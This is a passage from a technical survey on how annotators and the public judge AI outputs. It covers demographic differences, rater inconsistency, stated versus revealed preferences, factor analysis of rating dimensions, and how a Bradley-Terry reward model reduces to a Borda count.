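The closest comparison concerns images rather than text. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 prompts, each with the image an AI system made from it. The images came from a public challenge in which people submitted images they considered unsafe. Five raters trained in a safety policy had already labelled each image safe or unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues then recruited 637 people through Prolific, which finds paid participants for online studies, and balanced them across 30 combinations of gender, generation and ethnicity. These participants used a five-point scale to rate how harmful they found an image themselves and how harmful others would find it.

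The trained raters called 24% of the images unsafe by majority vote. Rastogi and colleagues set the crowd's verdict on each image by taking the higher of each person's two scores, and then the most common of those scores. The trained raters missed many of the images that the crowd considered harmful for showing bias, such as stereotypes about a religion. They missed a smaller share of the harmful sexual and violent images.

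The way Rastogi and colleagues chose the images probably exaggerates this gap. They looked for images that had split the earlier votes of the submitter and five trained raters, and their first preference was an even split. The submitter had always voted "unsafe", so an even split meant that the trained raters had called the image safe by three votes to two. The sample therefore favours such images. This selection explains less of the contrast between bias and other harms, although it may have been stricter for some topics than for others.

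The two groups also answered different questions. Trained raters judged whether an image broke a policy, and the crowd judged how harmful it was, so an image could comply with the policy and still offend people. Using the higher of each person's two scores also makes the crowd look more easily alarmed. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the trained raters, and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of policy knowledge from that of background. DIVE therefore shows that trained and untrained raters judge images differently, but not how much of the difference comes from values.

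Comparisons within the crowd are easier to interpret because everyone answered the same questions. When people rated harm to themselves, the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57. When people rated harm to others, these figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53. A habit of picking high numbers cannot easily explain why the gaps shrank, because it should affect both questions. The groups more likely differ in how the images affect them personally.

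These differences change few verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews by drawing five ratings at random from one group and five from everyone else. Black, South Asian and Latinx panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) of the 450 bias images that the other panels usually passed.

### Whether a score means the same thing in each group

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used the DIVE ratings to study how groups use the severity scale. They first chose a reference that labels each image safe or unsafe. For a score $s$ from 0 to 4, let $p(s)$ be the share of the images given that score which the reference calls unsafe. If a group's scores track severity, $p(s)$ should rise at every step. Their measure of this is

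$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\Big[p(s) - \max_{j \le i} p(j)\Big]$$

MPA stands for monotonic precision area, and dividing by 6 makes its maximum 1. If $p(s)$ in one group rises from 10% to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the MPA is 0.33. In another group, where the figures are 10%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 50%, the MPA is 0.27, because a score of 3 indicates no more danger than a score of 1. A second measure gives the probability that an unsafe image gets a higher score than a safe one.

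Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA when trained raters were the reference. These two groups separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups did, so their low MPA came from the finer steps of the scale. A developer who treats each step as an equal increase in harm would misread their scores even if they agreed with everyone else on which images were safe.

When the rest of the crowd served as the reference, Black groups had the lowest values on both measures, although they had not stood out against the trained raters. If they had only used the rating scale imprecisely, they should have had low values against both references, so they more likely disagreed with the rest of the crowd about which images were harmful. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the trained raters' guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups that the wider crowd overlooks.

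Annotators who follow guidelines can therefore be closer to one part of the public than that part is to the rest, which a single figure for the gap between annotators and the public would not show. Mishra and colleagues let each rater perceive severity differently instead of assuming a common scale, but they do not test for invariance. They acknowledge that their measures cannot explain why groups differ, and recommend adding qualitative research to find out.

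### The public and a company's written principles

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with about a third of them living in the United States. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts by personal preference. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions. It then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

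People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The meaning of 80% agreement depends on how often people agree with one another. Suppose the figure refers to pairs of responses, and on every pair 80% of people prefer the same response. A model that always sided with the majority would then agree with people 80% of the time, and no ranking could do better. If the majority were 90% on every pair, a model with 80% agreement would be siding with the majority on seven pairs out of eight.

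No annotators took part in the survey, so it does not compare them with the public. Annotators may interpret the Model Spec differently from GPT-5 Thinking, fill its gaps with their own preferences, or work from other instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the rankings depend on which model applies it. GPT-5 Thinking had also trained on data related to human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the public's than the Spec's text alone would have. Agreement between annotators and the public could be higher or lower than 80%.

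OpenAI tried to separate disagreements about how to read the Spec from disagreements about values. It classed a proposed change as a clarification if people wanted behaviour that the Spec already supported but described unclearly, and as a change of principle if they wanted something the Spec did not support. Clarifications therefore addressed the model's misreading of the Spec, not the public's. Participants' written explanations of their rankings helped OpenAI make this distinction, but it did not ask them whether the proposed changes matched what they meant.

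### Differences within the public

Petrova and colleagues also used HUMAINE, the American and British study described earlier, to compare demographic groups. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous language models for at least three turns. Participants chose an overall winner and also compared the models on four narrower qualities, including task performance and communication style.

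Petrova and colleagues calculated how far the 28 models' ranks within each demographic group differed from their overall ranks. The average shift was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

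Some of this movement is probably due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart. But chance should also move the ranks in political and ethnic groups, so the larger shift by age probably reflects a real difference. A difference in scale unit alone can't explain the shift, because it would leave the order of the models unchanged.

However, the age groups may have ranked the models differently because they discussed different topics, even if they value the same qualities in an answer to any given question. Participants chose their own topics, and a model that is good at health questions may be worse at discussing films. A researcher could test this explanation by comparing age groups within a topic, or by giving them the same conversations to judge.

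Older people also declared more overall ties, in 12.5% of comparisons among those aged 55 and over against 9.7% among those under 35. Ties on task performance rose from 32% among the youngest to 39% among the oldest, but tie rates on communication style were similar across age groups, between 17% and 20%, so older participants may have found task performance harder to judge. A response style, such as a reluctance to pick a winner, could also explain the difference. HUMAINE's statistical model uses the same tie parameter for every age group, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

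Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. Their conclusion that unrepresentative samples hide important differences supports demand for Prolific's services, although they have released the data for others to check. Everyone in the sample takes paid online studies, and census weights for age, ethnicity and politics cannot show how people who never take such studies would have voted. Eckman and colleagues recommend identifying characteristics that affect both people's willingness to annotate and their judgments. Education might affect both, but HUMAINE did not stratify by it. Community Alignment, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), includes groups of annotators in five countries that are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or politics.

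HUMAINE still gives developers a reason to check their annotators' ages. If most annotators are young, as the surveyed InstructGPT annotators were, their age alone may lead them to prefer different models from the public, even before any guidelines take effect.

### Inconsistent answers that look like different values

Response style is easier to study when the same person judges similar items more than once, which PRISM makes possible for conversations with language models. PRISM recruited 1,500 people across 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the original participants. Each person held up to seven conversations and rated the opening responses of up to four models from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, people instead rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100.

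Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave ratings at least 15 points apart to identical exchanges with the same language model. They judged that in 25 cases the content, such as a routine greeting, gave people no basis for a stable preference. In another 14, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

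In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points, but this overstates the inconsistency because most of the ratings were for pairs of prompts in which one was more harmful than the other. When the prompts had equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words.

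When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from having fewer ratings, because removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

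The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this gap rules out noise that is symmetric around a common average, but random answers can produce such a gap on a scale with fixed ends. Suppose everyone would rate a dangerous prompt 80 and a harmless one 20 if they paid attention. Annotators all pay attention, but 40% of the public's answers are random numbers with an average of 50. The public's average is then $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 50 = 68$ for the dangerous prompt and $0.6 \times 20 + 0.4 \times 50 = 32$ for the harmless one.

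The public looks 12 points more permissive than annotators on the dangerous prompt and 12 points stricter on the harmless one. If most prompts in a dataset are dangerous, a researcher will mainly see the first gap and may conclude that the public cares less about harm. People who answer carefully but avoid the ends of the scale would also appear to care less. Including plainly harmless prompts helps to test whether the public is really more permissive, because if it is, it should not rate those prompts as more harmful than annotators do.

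Developers who pool annotator and public preferences are likely to have this problem, because they screen annotators for care and agreement but usually want a public sample to include everyone. Simple demographic adjustments are unlikely to solve it, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained little or none of the variation in how consistent people were. Developers would therefore have to measure consistency directly, for example by repeating a few items.

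### What people say they want and what they reward

A developer might have survey answers from the public and ratings of responses from annotators. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that these two kinds of data can indicate different preferences even when they come from the same people. They analysed 1,396 PRISM participants, who had stated how important they found seven qualities, such as being factual or creative, before rating 29,347 responses from 21 language models.

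Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt. Holding other measured features constant, a response one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, although the survey had not asked about length. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference, even though participants had rated the importance of safety at an average of 80.5 out of 100.

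The researchers then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. They first measured each quality from the text, for instance by counting numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". With these measures, stated priorities made little difference. One standard deviation of extra priority raised the reward for a quality by 0.09 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25. When they instead measured how strongly other participants associated each quality with the language model that wrote the response, the effect was 0.93 points and clearly different from zero.

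People's stated values and their ratings are therefore more consistent than they appear in the text measures. Someone who wants factual answers doesn't necessarily want more numbers and capital letters. A developer who used such measures to compare the public's stated priorities with annotators' choices could mistake a poor measure of "factual" for a difference in values. The better result is also limited, because the 21 models' reputations for different qualities were strongly correlated, though Chen and colleagues still found a smaller effect after removing the models' overall reputation.

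Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict that weight. A survey that asks the public about answer length may therefore be easier to convert into rewards than one that asks how much people value helpfulness.

The preference for longer responses was also stronger in conversations about controversial topics, by 1.7 points per standard deviation of length. This is a serious concern for HUMAINE, where participants chose their own topics. If one age group discussed controversial topics more often than another, it would appear to have a stronger preference for longer responses, even if the two groups had the same preferences within each topic.

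When Chen and colleagues tried to predict which response an individual would prefer, adding demographic information and measures of experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points from a baseline of 65.8%. This does not contradict HUMAINE's finding about age. A small difference between age groups, averaged over thousands of votes, can change the ranking of closely matched models even if it barely helps predict one person's choice between two answers.

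### What a direct test still needs

Psychometric tests of raters have come closer to the full procedure than these studies of the public, but they compared other groups. Sachdeva and Boudol, for example, compared language models with people rating hate speech. In the largest disagreements, the models' answers seemed to reflect a more literal reading of the questions about severe hatred than people's answers did, while the models applied the general label "hate speech" more broadly. This suggests different readings of the questions, but doesn't show whether paid annotators and the public differ in the same way.

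DIVE would be a good starting point for a direct test, because trained raters and a wider crowd have already judged the same images. The trained raters would need to answer the crowd's questions on the same five-point scale. Both groups would also need to answer more questions about each image, because DIVE has only two harm ratings and a researcher needs at least four questions to test whether a single factor fits one group's answers. In a similar test of a chatbot, the questions could cover accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone.

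Such a test still couldn't separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of whom the developer hires. To do that, the developer could have new annotators rate one set of responses before they see the guidelines and a similar set afterwards, randomizing which set comes first. If the annotators resembled the public at first and diverged from it afterwards, the guidelines would be the likely cause. If they differed from the start, recruitment and screening would be the more likely cause.

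## How can one tell how many dimensions the preferences have?

Before running any of the tests above, a researcher has to decide how many dimensions the scale has. A reward model's scale has one. Whether one is enough depends more on how many ways people differ in weighing the qualities of responses than on how many qualities there are.

### Many qualities can fit on one scale

One score can represent any number of qualities if everyone trades them off at the same rate. Suppose instead that some people give accuracy a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1, while others give both a weight of 1. A response with an accuracy of 3 and no warmth is worth 6 to the first group and 3 to the second. A response with an accuracy of 1 and a warmth of 3 is worth 5 to the first group and 4 to the second. The two groups prefer different responses, so no single score can represent both groups, but two scores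 can, one for each set of weights. The same two scores can also represent people whose weights fall in between. For example, someone who gives accuracy a weight of 1.5 and warmth a weight of 1 values each response at the average of its two scores.

In general, the number of scores needed is the largest number of sets of weights one can pick without any being a combination of the rest. This number can't exceed the number of qualities or the number of kinds of people. If all annotators shared one set of weights and the whole public shared another, two scores would be enough, even for responses with a hundred qualities.

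A reward model that outputs one number can draw on several qualities whether or not people agree on their weights. Evidence that it does so therefore doesn't settle how many dimensions the preferences have. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained simple classifiers to read six qualities from the internal representations of reward models. Using one reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers told harmful from harmless responses with 90.9% accuracy and verbose from succinct ones with 82.2%. Using the ordinary chat model of the same family and size, they already reached 80.4% and 79.1%.

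### Counting the factors behind ratings

When people rate responses on several questions, exploratory factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved factors that could explain why the answers are correlated. Suppose the questions are about accuracy, completeness, warmth and tone, and have these correlations:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

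The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how much the answers vary along each of four uncorrelated directions. The largest is the greatest variance that any weighted sum of the answers can have if the squared weights add up to one. That sum gives each question a weight of 0.5 and has a variance of 2.0. The next direction contrasts accuracy and completeness with warmth and tone, and has a variance of 1.2. The other two eigenvalues are 0.4 each. All four add up to 4, the number of questions.

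A common rule is to keep factors with eigenvalues above 1, because a factor should explain more variance than a single question does. That rule gives two factors here. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the researcher looks for where the curve flattens out. The large drop from 1.2 to 0.4 also suggests two factors.

The rule can miss a factor. If the correlations of 0.2 rise to 0.4, the eigenvalues become 2.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. Only one exceeds 1, although the questions still form two pairs. The rule can also count noise as a factor, because even unrelated questions have small correlations in a finite sample. To correct for this, parallel analysis simulates unrelated questions with the same sample size and keeps only the eigenvalues that exceed their simulated counterparts. With 100 responses and four unrelated questions, the largest two eigenvalues would average about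 1.2 and 1.1. The eigenvalues of 2.0 and 1.2 in the first example both exceed these averages, though the second does so only narrowly.

A confirmatory analysis starts from a hypothesis about which questions measure which factor and estimates the correlation between the factors. If accuracy and completeness measure one factor and warmth and tone another, that correlation is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, in the first example and 0.67 in the second. If questions from different pairs were as highly correlated as questions from the same pair, the correlation between the factors would be 1, and all four questions would measure a single factor.

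### Four factors in HUMAINE's pilot

Petrova and colleagues faced this problem when choosing the questions for HUMAINE. In a pilot study, 514 Americans did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or choosing a gift, each with a different language model. They rated each experience on 30 metrics, including usefulness, accuracy, tone and transparency.

Four eigenvalues exceeded 1. Petrova and colleagues then tried models with three, four and five factors. In the three- and five-factor models, the factors accounted for more than 100% of the variance of some metrics, which is impossible and usually means that the model has the wrong number of factors or too little data. The four-factor model was more stable.

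They also tested a theory with five factors: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, but an estimate can when the true value is close to 1. After allowing for noise, participants who rated a model highly on one factor rated it equally highly on the other, so the data gave no basis for two separate scores.

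Participants may have formed a general impression of each model and used it to answer both sets of questions. Or they may have been able to tell effectiveness from reasoning, but the models that did the tasks well also reasoned well. A researcher could test this by including responses that reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. If ratings of effectiveness and reasoning still rose and fell together, a general impression would be the better explanation.

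Petrova and colleagues settled on four scales partly by judgment. They report that adaptiveness also merged with effectiveness and reasoning, but they kept a separate scale for fluidity and adaptiveness to preserve some conceptual detail. They note that all four scales were internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of .969 for the eight questions on task performance. That alpha implies an average correlation of about .80 between those questions, but it doesn't show that they are less correlated with questions on other scales. They also don't report a parallel analysis. With 514 independent respondents and 30 unrelated questions, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1.5 by chance, so an eigenvalue slightly above 1 is weak evidence of a factor.

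In the main study, the rankings of language models differed between the four qualities. Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on communication style, and Magistral Medium came second on fluidity but twelfth on trust. Magistral was also the favourite of younger Americans, which would make sense if younger people care more about fluidity. Factor analysis of the ratings cannot test this, because it shows which qualities people perceive together, not how much each one matters to them. A researcher could instead predict each participant's overall winner from their verdicts on the four qualities, separately for each age group. If the resulting weights were proportional across age groups, one overall score could still represent every group's preferences.

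### How much a general factor explains

The number of factors may matter less than how much they have in common. In a bifactor model, each question measures a general factor, shared by all the questions, and one specific factor, shared by a few. The usual measure of the general factor's importance is hierarchical omega, the share of the total score's variance that comes from it:

$$\omega_H = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_{i}\right)^2}{\text{Var}\left(\sum_i X_i\right)}$$

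Here $\lambda_i$ is the loading of question $i$ on the general factor. In the example with correlations of 0.6 and 0.2, each question has a general loading of $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45. The numerator is $(4 \times 0.45)^2 = 3.2$. The variance of the total is the sum of all 16 entries in the correlation matrix, which is 8. Omega is therefore $3.2/8 = 0.4$, and most of the variation in the total score comes from the specific factors and noise. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.4, omega rises to 0.67.

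A high omega suggests that a single total summarises the ratings well on average. It is less reassuring when a developer trains a language model on that total, because the model can learn to produce responses that score well on one specific factor and poorly on the others. Such responses may have been rare in the data used to calculate omega. Omega also cannot show whether annotators and the public would give the specific factors the same weight.

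### Do the comparisons add up?

Comparisons provide only one verdict per pair, so there are no questions to correlate. A researcher can instead test whether the differences in score add up, as Bakshi and colleagues did with votes from Chatbot Arena. If $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$ with 73.1% each, $A$ should beat $C$ with 88.1%. The departure from this rule is

$$D = \text{logit}(p_{AC}) - \text{logit}(p_{AB}) - \text{logit}(p_{BC})$$

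where $\text{logit}(p)$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 400 people judge each pair, and 292 prefer $A$ to $B$, 292 prefer $B$ to $C$ and 328 prefer $A$ to $C$, then $D$ is −0.47 with a standard error of 0.21. The departure is statistically significant, but only just, so the check needs many votes per pair. It also needs people to compare every pair in a set of responses to the same prompt. With five responses, there are ten pairs but only four score differences to estimate, which leaves six independent checks.

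Different populations produce different patterns:

| Population | $A$ over $B$ | $B$ over $C$ | $A$ over $C$ | One-scale prediction for $A$ over $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same scores and unit | 73.1% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Same scores, but half choose at random | 73.1% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 88.1% |
| Three camps with rotated rankings | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Two equal camps with opposite scores | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

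In the second row, half the people choose at random, and the rest pick the better response 96.2% of the time when the responses are adjacent and 99.8% when $A$ faces $C$. Everyone who answers carefully agrees on the order, so there is only one dimension, yet additivity fails badly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several. But the failure may be too small to notice. If half the votes come from annotators with a unit of 1 and half from a public with a unit of 0.5, as in the worked example, $A$ beats $C$ 80.6% of the time instead of the predicted 81.4%.

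The third row contains a cycle. One camp ranks the responses $A$, $B$, $C$, another $B$, $C$, $A$, and the third $C$, $A$, $B$, so two of the three camps prefer $A$ to $B$, two prefer $B$ to $C$, and two prefer $C$ to $A$. A cycle is stronger evidence against a single scale than a failure of additivity, because differences in unit cannot cause it. If everyone shares the same order and has a positive unit, the majority follows that order. Two dimensions are enough to represent the three camps.

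One person's choices can also form a cycle, and then extra dimensions may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. For example, someone might choose the warmer of two responses unless they differ in accuracy by more than one point:

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 3 |
| $B$ | 2 | 2 |
| $C$ | 3 | 1 |

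This person prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ for their warmth, but $C$ to $A$ for its accuracy. No fixed weights on accuracy and warmth can reproduce this cycle, because they give each response one total. A researcher can detect such cycles only if people judge the pairs separately, because pairs that a developer extracts from one annotator's ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, cannot form a cycle.

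In the fourth row, two opposed camps, like those described earlier, split evenly on every pair. A scale on which all three responses are equal fits their votes perfectly, so the votes pass the additivity check even though the camps are opposed.

### Directions in which responses differ

Another method looks for dimensions in the responses themselves. The last step of a reward model usually multiplies a long list of numbers that represents the response, $\phi(x,A)$, by a list of weights $w$ and adds up the results to get the reward. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, replace this single set of weights with many. For each comparison, they compute

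$$z = \phi(x, A_{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(x, A_{\text{rejected}})$$

Luo and colleagues then apply principal component analysis, which finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the differences $z$. The first component is the direction in which the differences vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most, and so on. They use each component as the weights of a separate reward, and call the result a Decomposed Reward Model. Gemma 2B, a small model, represents each response with 2,048 numbers, so it yields 2,048 rewards. They analysed 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models.

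Some components matched recognisable qualities. On a test of which response was more humorous and entertaining, an ordinary single reward built on Gemma 2B was right 69.0% of the time, and the best of the first 100 components was right 96.4% of the time. On user-friendliness, the figures were 50.6% and 79.8%. Luo and colleagues chose the best component using the same examples they used to report its accuracy, which exaggerates the improvement, although luck is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

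In a fairer test, they used five labelled examples of each quality to decide how much weight each of the 100 components should get, then tested the combination on new examples. They also tried 100 random directions instead of the components. Average accuracy over five qualities was as follows:

| Base model | Single reward | Best set of random directions | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
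| Llama 3 8B | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

The components did best with both models. With Gemma, though, random directions gave nearly three quarters of the improvement, so more of the benefit came from having many rewards and a few examples of the target quality than from finding the right dimensions.

The method also cannot count the ways people differ. If every annotator had made the opposite choice, each $z$ would become $-z$, and the covariance matrix and its components would stay the same. The choices affect the components only through the average of $z$, which the method subtracts. A dataset labelled by one person would also yield 2,048 components. The components describe how the pairs of responses vary, and the annotators' preferences enter only when someone uses labelled examples to weight the components. A developer could use the components to find qualities on which annotators and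 the public might disagree, then test each one with votes from both groups.

### When votes are anonymous

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* credits Qin and colleagues with the result mentioned earlier, that pairwise votes alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, but it comes from Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In their model, each person has a set of weights $\beta$ and values a response at $\beta \cdot \psi$, where $\psi$ lists its qualities. Suppose half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half $-\beta$. For two responses whose qualities differ by $\Delta$, the share preferring the first is

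$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(\beta \cdot \Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-\beta \cdot \Delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. Every pair splits evenly whatever $\beta$ is. A population divided over warmth therefore produces the same votes as one divided over length, or one in which nobody has any preference. More voters would not help if each person judges only one pair.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can help. Suppose half the population has scores of 2, 0 and −2 for $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the other half has the reverse. Each pair splits evenly, just as it would if people had no preferences. But $B$ is the first choice of only 11.7%, because one half usually chooses $A$ and the other usually chooses $C$. If people had no preferences, it would be 33.3%.

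Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012) that, under certain conditions, infinitely many such choices reveal the full distribution of weights. Each person needs to make only one choice, without ranking the rest. The responses must vary widely enough in their qualities, and people's weights must be unrelated to which responses they see. The second condition would fail in a study like HUMAINE, where participants choose their own topics, if people interested in health weigh accuracy more heavily.

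One can also infer little from the guarantee about performance at ordinary sample sizes. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per simulated user. For the two opposites, their method for discovering groups was 51.5% and 55.0% accurate when users chose between two options, and 58.4% accurate for both when users chose among three. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three options than with two.

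A developer who knows who cast each vote can also learn people's weights from ordinary comparisons, but needs many comparisons per person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that each person must judge at least as many different pairs as the model has qualities. Gemma 2B represents a response with 2,048 numbers. If each number counts as a quality, each person would have to judge at least 2,048 pairs, and would have to judge some of them repeatedly because the calculation uses the probability of each choice.

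Repeated votes from the same people can answer a simpler question, which is how much of the disagreement on a pair is lasting. Anonymous votes cannot separate lasting disagreement from wavering, as noted earlier. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such votes also cannot reveal how many people have no preference and choose only because the format forces them to. Letting people abstain identifies those without a preference. For lasting disagreement, they compare how often two votes differ when they come from different people and when they come from the same person:

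$$P(\text{two people differ}) - P(\text{one person differs from themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $\tau$ measures lasting disagreement. It is the variance between people in their average vote, with $A$ counted as 1 and $B$ as −1.

Suppose 73.1% of votes favour $A$. Two votes from different people then differ 39.3% of the time. If each person chooses $A$ with probability 73.1%, two votes from one person also differ 39.3% of the time, and $\tau$ is zero. If 73.1% of people always choose $A$ and the rest always choose $B$, two votes from one person never differ, and $\tau$ is 0.79. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on synthetic data, in which a person's two votes are independent given that person's preference. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

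Lasting disagreement on one pair doesn't show how many dimensions there are. The same people must vote on several pairs, so that a researcher can check whether those who disagree on one pair also disagree on others. Suppose ten pairs each contain a hedged and a direct answer. Half the voters are annotators, who prefer the hedged answer 73.1% of the time, and half are members of the public, who prefer it 26.9% of the time. Someone who picks the hedged answer in one pair is then more likely to pick it in the next. The correlation between any two pairs is 0.21, and the largest eigenvalue of the ten-by-ten correlation matrix is 2.9. If everyone shared one scale and unit, and their errors were independent, the correlations would be zero.

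Differences in how carefully people choose can also produce a large eigenvalue. If some people choose at random and others choose carefully, the careful ones will pick the better response in pair after pair, so their votes will be correlated. The researcher can distinguish this from a difference in preferences by checking which responses the correlated votes favour. If care is the cause, they will favour the better response in every kind of pair, whereas a disagreement about hedging should appear only in pairs that differ in hedging.

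### Groups and dimensions can be confused

A difference between groups can look like an extra dimension. Suppose four questions are unrelated among annotators and also unrelated among the public, but the public's answers are one standard deviation higher on all four because it uses the rating scale more generously. If the two groups are pooled in equal numbers, the correlation between any two questions is 0.2, and the largest eigenvalue is 1.6. In a reasonably large sample, parallel analysis would find a factor that exists in neither group.

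The opposite can happen when one group is small. If the public casts only 5% of the votes on the ten hedged pairs, the largest eigenvalue falls from 2.9 to about 1.4. With 200 voters, ten unrelated pairs would produce an eigenvalue of about that size by chance. A developer who pools many annotators with a few members of the public might conclude that one dimension is enough only because the sample includes so few people whose preferences need a second. Analyzing each group separately avoids the first problem. Avoiding the second requires a large enough public sample and a direct comparison of the two groups' weights.

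Assuming the wrong number of dimensions can also make an invariance test misleading. Suppose annotators rate answers to coding questions and the public rates answers to everyday questions. Both groups use every item on the rating form in the same way, but the coding answers are more accurate and the everyday answers are warmer. A researcher who assumes one dimension will compare answers with the same total score. Among these, the coding answers will have scored higher on accuracy and the everyday answers higher on warmth. The public will therefore appear to give higher warmth ratings than annotators to answers of equal quality, and the test will flag the warmth item even though it works the same way in both groups.

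Too many dimensions can hide a real difference between the groups. If guidelines lead annotators to overrate hedged answers, a researcher can improve the fit by adding a hedging factor on which the two groups' answers happen to have different averages. The extra factor then absorbs the shift that the test was meant to detect. It is safer to choose the number of factors within each group before fitting the multi-group models described earlier, and to add a factor only if it also explains differences between responses rated by the same group.

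## What happens when several values are forced into one score?

A developer can fit a Bradley-Terry model to any set of comparisons, even when people's preferences need more than one dimension to describe. The model still gives each response a single number, so it has to resolve every disagreement by some rule, which social choice theory can help identify.

### The fit ranks responses by how often they win

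The rule turns out to be an old one. The Borda count takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put it forward in the eighteenth century. For each response, it adds up the shares of people who prefer that response to each of the others:

$$\text{Borda}(A) = \sum_{B \neq A} P(A \succ B)$$

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to mixed judgments ranks responses in exactly this order. The proof starts from the fact that at the best-fitting rewards, a small change to any one reward no longer improves the fit. For response $A$, this gives

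$$\sum_{B \neq A} \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \sum_{B \neq A} P(A \succ B)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $A$, and the right side is $A$'s Borda total. The fit therefore reproduces each response's total wins, though not its result against any particular rival. Adding ½ to both sides, as if $A$ had also tied with itself, turns the left side into $f(r(A))$, where $f(t) = \sum_B \sigma(t - r(B))$ and the sum covers all responses. This function is the same for every response and increases with $t$, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward.

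The theorem applies to one prompt and assumes that the developer has enough votes to know every share exactly. It also assumes that people compare all pairs equally often and that each response can take any score. A response that wins every comparison would have an infinite reward, so Siththaranjan and colleagues also cover fits with a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps them finite. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* relaxes the condition on pairs by allowing the two responses to be independent draws from any one distribution. A win against a common response then counts for more than a win against a rare one. Two samples from the same language model meet the relaxed condition, but a draft paired with its own revision does not.

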